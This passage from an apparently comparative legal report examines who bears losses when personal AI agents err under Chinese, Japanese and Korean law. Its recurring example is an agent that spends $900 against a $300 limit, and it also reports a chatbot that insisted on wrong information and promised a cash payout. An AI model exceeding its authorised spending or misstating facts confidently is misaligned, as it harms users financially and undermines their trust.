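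An agent that spends $900 when its limit is $300 breaks that last rule. But the Opinions do not place payments in any of the three groups, so it is unclear whether a user may authorise a budget in advance or has to approve every purchase. They also do not specify who must refund the extra $600. They ask platforms to define both sides' rights and responsibilities fairly in their user agreements, which leaves the companies to set the initial terms.

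The Opinions call for supervision based on risk. In sensitive sectors, regulators decide where companies may use agents and can require filing, testing and recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mostly on companies' own assessments, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A personal agent is hard to classify this way because it may draft an email and then pay a hospital bill.

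The November notice has more practical force because manufacturers need a network access permit to sell a phone in China. Phones, tablets and wearables with built-in agents must now pass tests of how the agent works on the device, and the maker must assess whether criminals could use it for fraud. Each agent should have a unique identity code that follows national standards, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) ("Ministry strengthens network access management for agent devices"). After a major change, the maker must report to the ministry and test the device again.

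The ministry had begun approving such phones before it published the notice. It approved the first, a newer Nubia phone with the Doubao agent, in late August and four others in September (Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026)). ByteDance's agent went from a blocked prototype to a licensed product in nine months.

A permit does not guarantee access to other companies' apps. In October, companies refused to let the Doubao agent operate 151 apps, including WeChat, Alipay, Taobao and the AI app DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). The refusals followed a 30-day consultation ByteDance held on its rules for automated screen use.

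The notice gives developers an official way to make such refusals. 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes it as encouraging app developers to declare whether they agree to let agents operate their apps. 东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026), reprinted from a securities newspaper, reports that developers must consent with an electronic signature before agents may operate their apps. On this stricter reading, silence counts as a refusal, so agents may not operate the thousands of apps whose developers never reply.

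An agent would then need permission from both the user and the app, which is close to what Amazon has been asking American courts for. This helps security, since a bank can refuse an agent it cannot recognise, but it also lets Tencent or Alibaba refuse a competitor without giving a reason. Both companies signed the November pact, which promises better interoperability between agents, three weeks after their apps appeared on the list of refusals. The two positions can be consistent, because a company may reasonably object to software that taps its screens while accepting agents that identify themselves and connect through an official channel. *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (快科技, 2026) describes the pact as relying on supervision by industry bodies and the public, so a rival that remained shut out could do little to enforce it.

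### The older Chinese laws that decide who pays

China's earlier AI rules focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection, according to IAPP's *China's new AI rules*. These rules still apply to companies that offer agents. Rules from 2022 cover algorithms that rank or recommend options, which would include those an agent uses to choose flights. They also forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. The 2023 measures on generative AI make providers responsible for the content their services produce.

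Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a company whose handling of personal data causes harm has to prove that it was not at fault. A company that relies on consent also needs separate consent for sensitive data such as health records and bank accounts. That is hard to get for an agent that reads whatever is on the screen, as with the friend's email that Muse might read in Britain. The legal scholar Wang Yuan, whom Sacks discusses, proposes consent that users can adjust as the agent works, but warns that too many pop-ups would make it useless.

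The E-Commerce Law of 2018 is more helpful than any of the new measures for a mistaken purchase. Under article 48, a contract made through an automated system binds the party who uses the system. That wording fits a personal agent better than India's, which depends on who programmed the system. The traveller would therefore normally be bound by the contract for the $900 ticket.

Article 57 makes the payment company bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless it can prove that the user was at fault. Alipay would probably argue that the traveller was at fault for giving an agent access to the account, or that the payment was authorised. Either argument could succeed, but Alipay would have to rely on records that may not show whether a person or an agent tapped the screen. The law therefore gives payment companies a financial reason to keep unidentified agents out. If Alipay won, the traveller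 would have to claim from the agent's provider. China's Civil Code does not let a provider exclude liability for property losses it causes deliberately or through gross negligence, though a cap on liability for ordinary negligence might still be valid.

Liability for harmful advice mostly depends on negligence. In a case made public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on a claim by a user whom a chatbot had given wrong information about a university. The chatbot had insisted that it was right and offered the user 100,000 yuan if it was not. The court held that the offer did not bind the company, because the AI was not a legal person and the company had not made the offer itself. It also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault. The user lost because the company had warned about errors and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy.

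Air Canada lost a case that looks similar, but its chatbot was there to explain the airline's own fares, while the Chinese user had asked a general chatbot about a university its provider did not run. A user injured by health advice would also have a stronger claim than one who only wasted time, because a court could expect more care where a mistake can injure someone. Since 2022, China has forbidden online clinics to let AI generate prescriptions automatically, so a service like Doctronic's in Utah could not lawfully run in China unless a doctor made the prescribing decisions.

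### Why the state promotes what it restricts

The Chinese government wants people to use agents. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published its "AI+" policy, which aims for agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The May Opinions list 19 areas of use and encourage agents for shopping and bill payment, though they also warn against unauthorised actions.

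In November the internet regulator republished the Xinhua article *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* ("Agents spread as 'digital employees' enter every industry") by 周, 王 and 李 (2026). The article describes a Nubia phone with Doubao that books a ride home after one spoken sentence. It also reports that the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. It names privacy leaks, agents exceeding their authority and loss of control as obstacles to wider use.

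Controlling agents can also help promote them. People are unlikely to give a phone their bank password if they expect to lose their money, so fraud tests can support adoption. Geopolitechs summarises the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The weakness of this approach is that an official with an adoption target has less reason to slow down a popular product. Identity codes and permits also help the state trace what agents do, which is useful after a fraud but gives it another way to watch its citizens.

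The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, so more law may follow. For now, like Singapore, China gives voluntary advice on how agents should behave, but it controls the devices and apps much more closely than Singapore does.

### Japan: guidance on the Civil Code

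Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls for companies to cooperate with government policy but contains no penalties. The economy ministry has published guidance on how existing civil liability rules apply to AI, which creates no new right to compensation and does not bind courts.

In 2018, the ministry addressed a simple version of the shopping problem in its guidelines on electronic commerce, which considered smart speakers. If a speaker mistakes a voice on television for an order, there is generally no contract, because the user never meant to buy anything. Geoffrey Fowler, who had asked OpenAI's Operator only to find cheap eggs, could make a similar argument in Japan, but the shop would answer that he had given the agent access to a working account.

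The traveller with the $900 ticket did mean to buy a flight, so a Japanese court would more likely treat the overspending as a mistake. The Civil Code lets people cancel a contract over an important mistake, but usually not if they were grossly negligent. A 2001 law lets consumers who order online cancel even then, unless the seller's site asked them to confirm the order. An agent normally clicks through the confirmation page, so the traveller would often lose this protection.

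The traveller would then claim against the provider for breach of contract or negligence. Japan's Consumer Contract Act voids terms that exclude all of a business's liability for damage. A business can cap its liability for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence, and the term must make clear that the cap covers only ordinary negligence. A provider that had never tested its spending limits might be found grossly negligent and lose its cap.

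Japan's health ministry has held since 2018 that a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the final diagnosis and treatment. If a personal agent advises a patient directly, without a doctor involved, the patient has to prove that the provider was negligent. Japan's strict product liability law covers only movable goods, which excludes an agent that runs on a company's servers, but software built into a device can make the device defective. A patient injured by an agent that came with a phone might therefore have a claim against the phone's maker without proving negligence, while someone who downloaded the same agent would not.

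### South Korea: an AI statute that leaves compensation to other laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it bases companies' duties on risk, but it imposes fewer duties and smaller fines. Companies must tell users in advance that a service relies on generative AI, and must label what it produces. Large foreign providers need a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

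The stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Providers of such AI must manage risks, arrange human supervision, protect users and keep records. Shopping is not a listed field, so the Act requires little for the $900 ticket beyond telling the traveller that the agent is an AI.

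Older laws govern the purchase. Korea's electronic transactions statute attributes a message sent by an automatic program to the person it was sent for, so the traveller will usually be bound to buy the ticket. Banks must cover losses from forged credentials and hacking, but can avoid or reduce that liability if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by handing the credentials to someone else. The traveller's remaining claim is against the provider. Korean law, like Japanese law, does not let standard terms exclude liability for gross negligence.

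The Act could matter more to a patient. If an agent overlooks a dangerous drug combination like the one in the Utah example, it may count as high-impact AI. Companies must check beforehand whether their AI is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry for a ruling. The provider of a general agent would probably argue that it never offered a health service, much as Meta could argue about recruitment in Europe.

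Even if the Act applied, it would not award the patient any money. The patient would sue for negligence and could cite missing supervision or records as evidence of carelessness. Under the Act, people affected by AI should also be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind the AI's result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. The patient could use such an explanation to find out whether the agent had considered the second drug.
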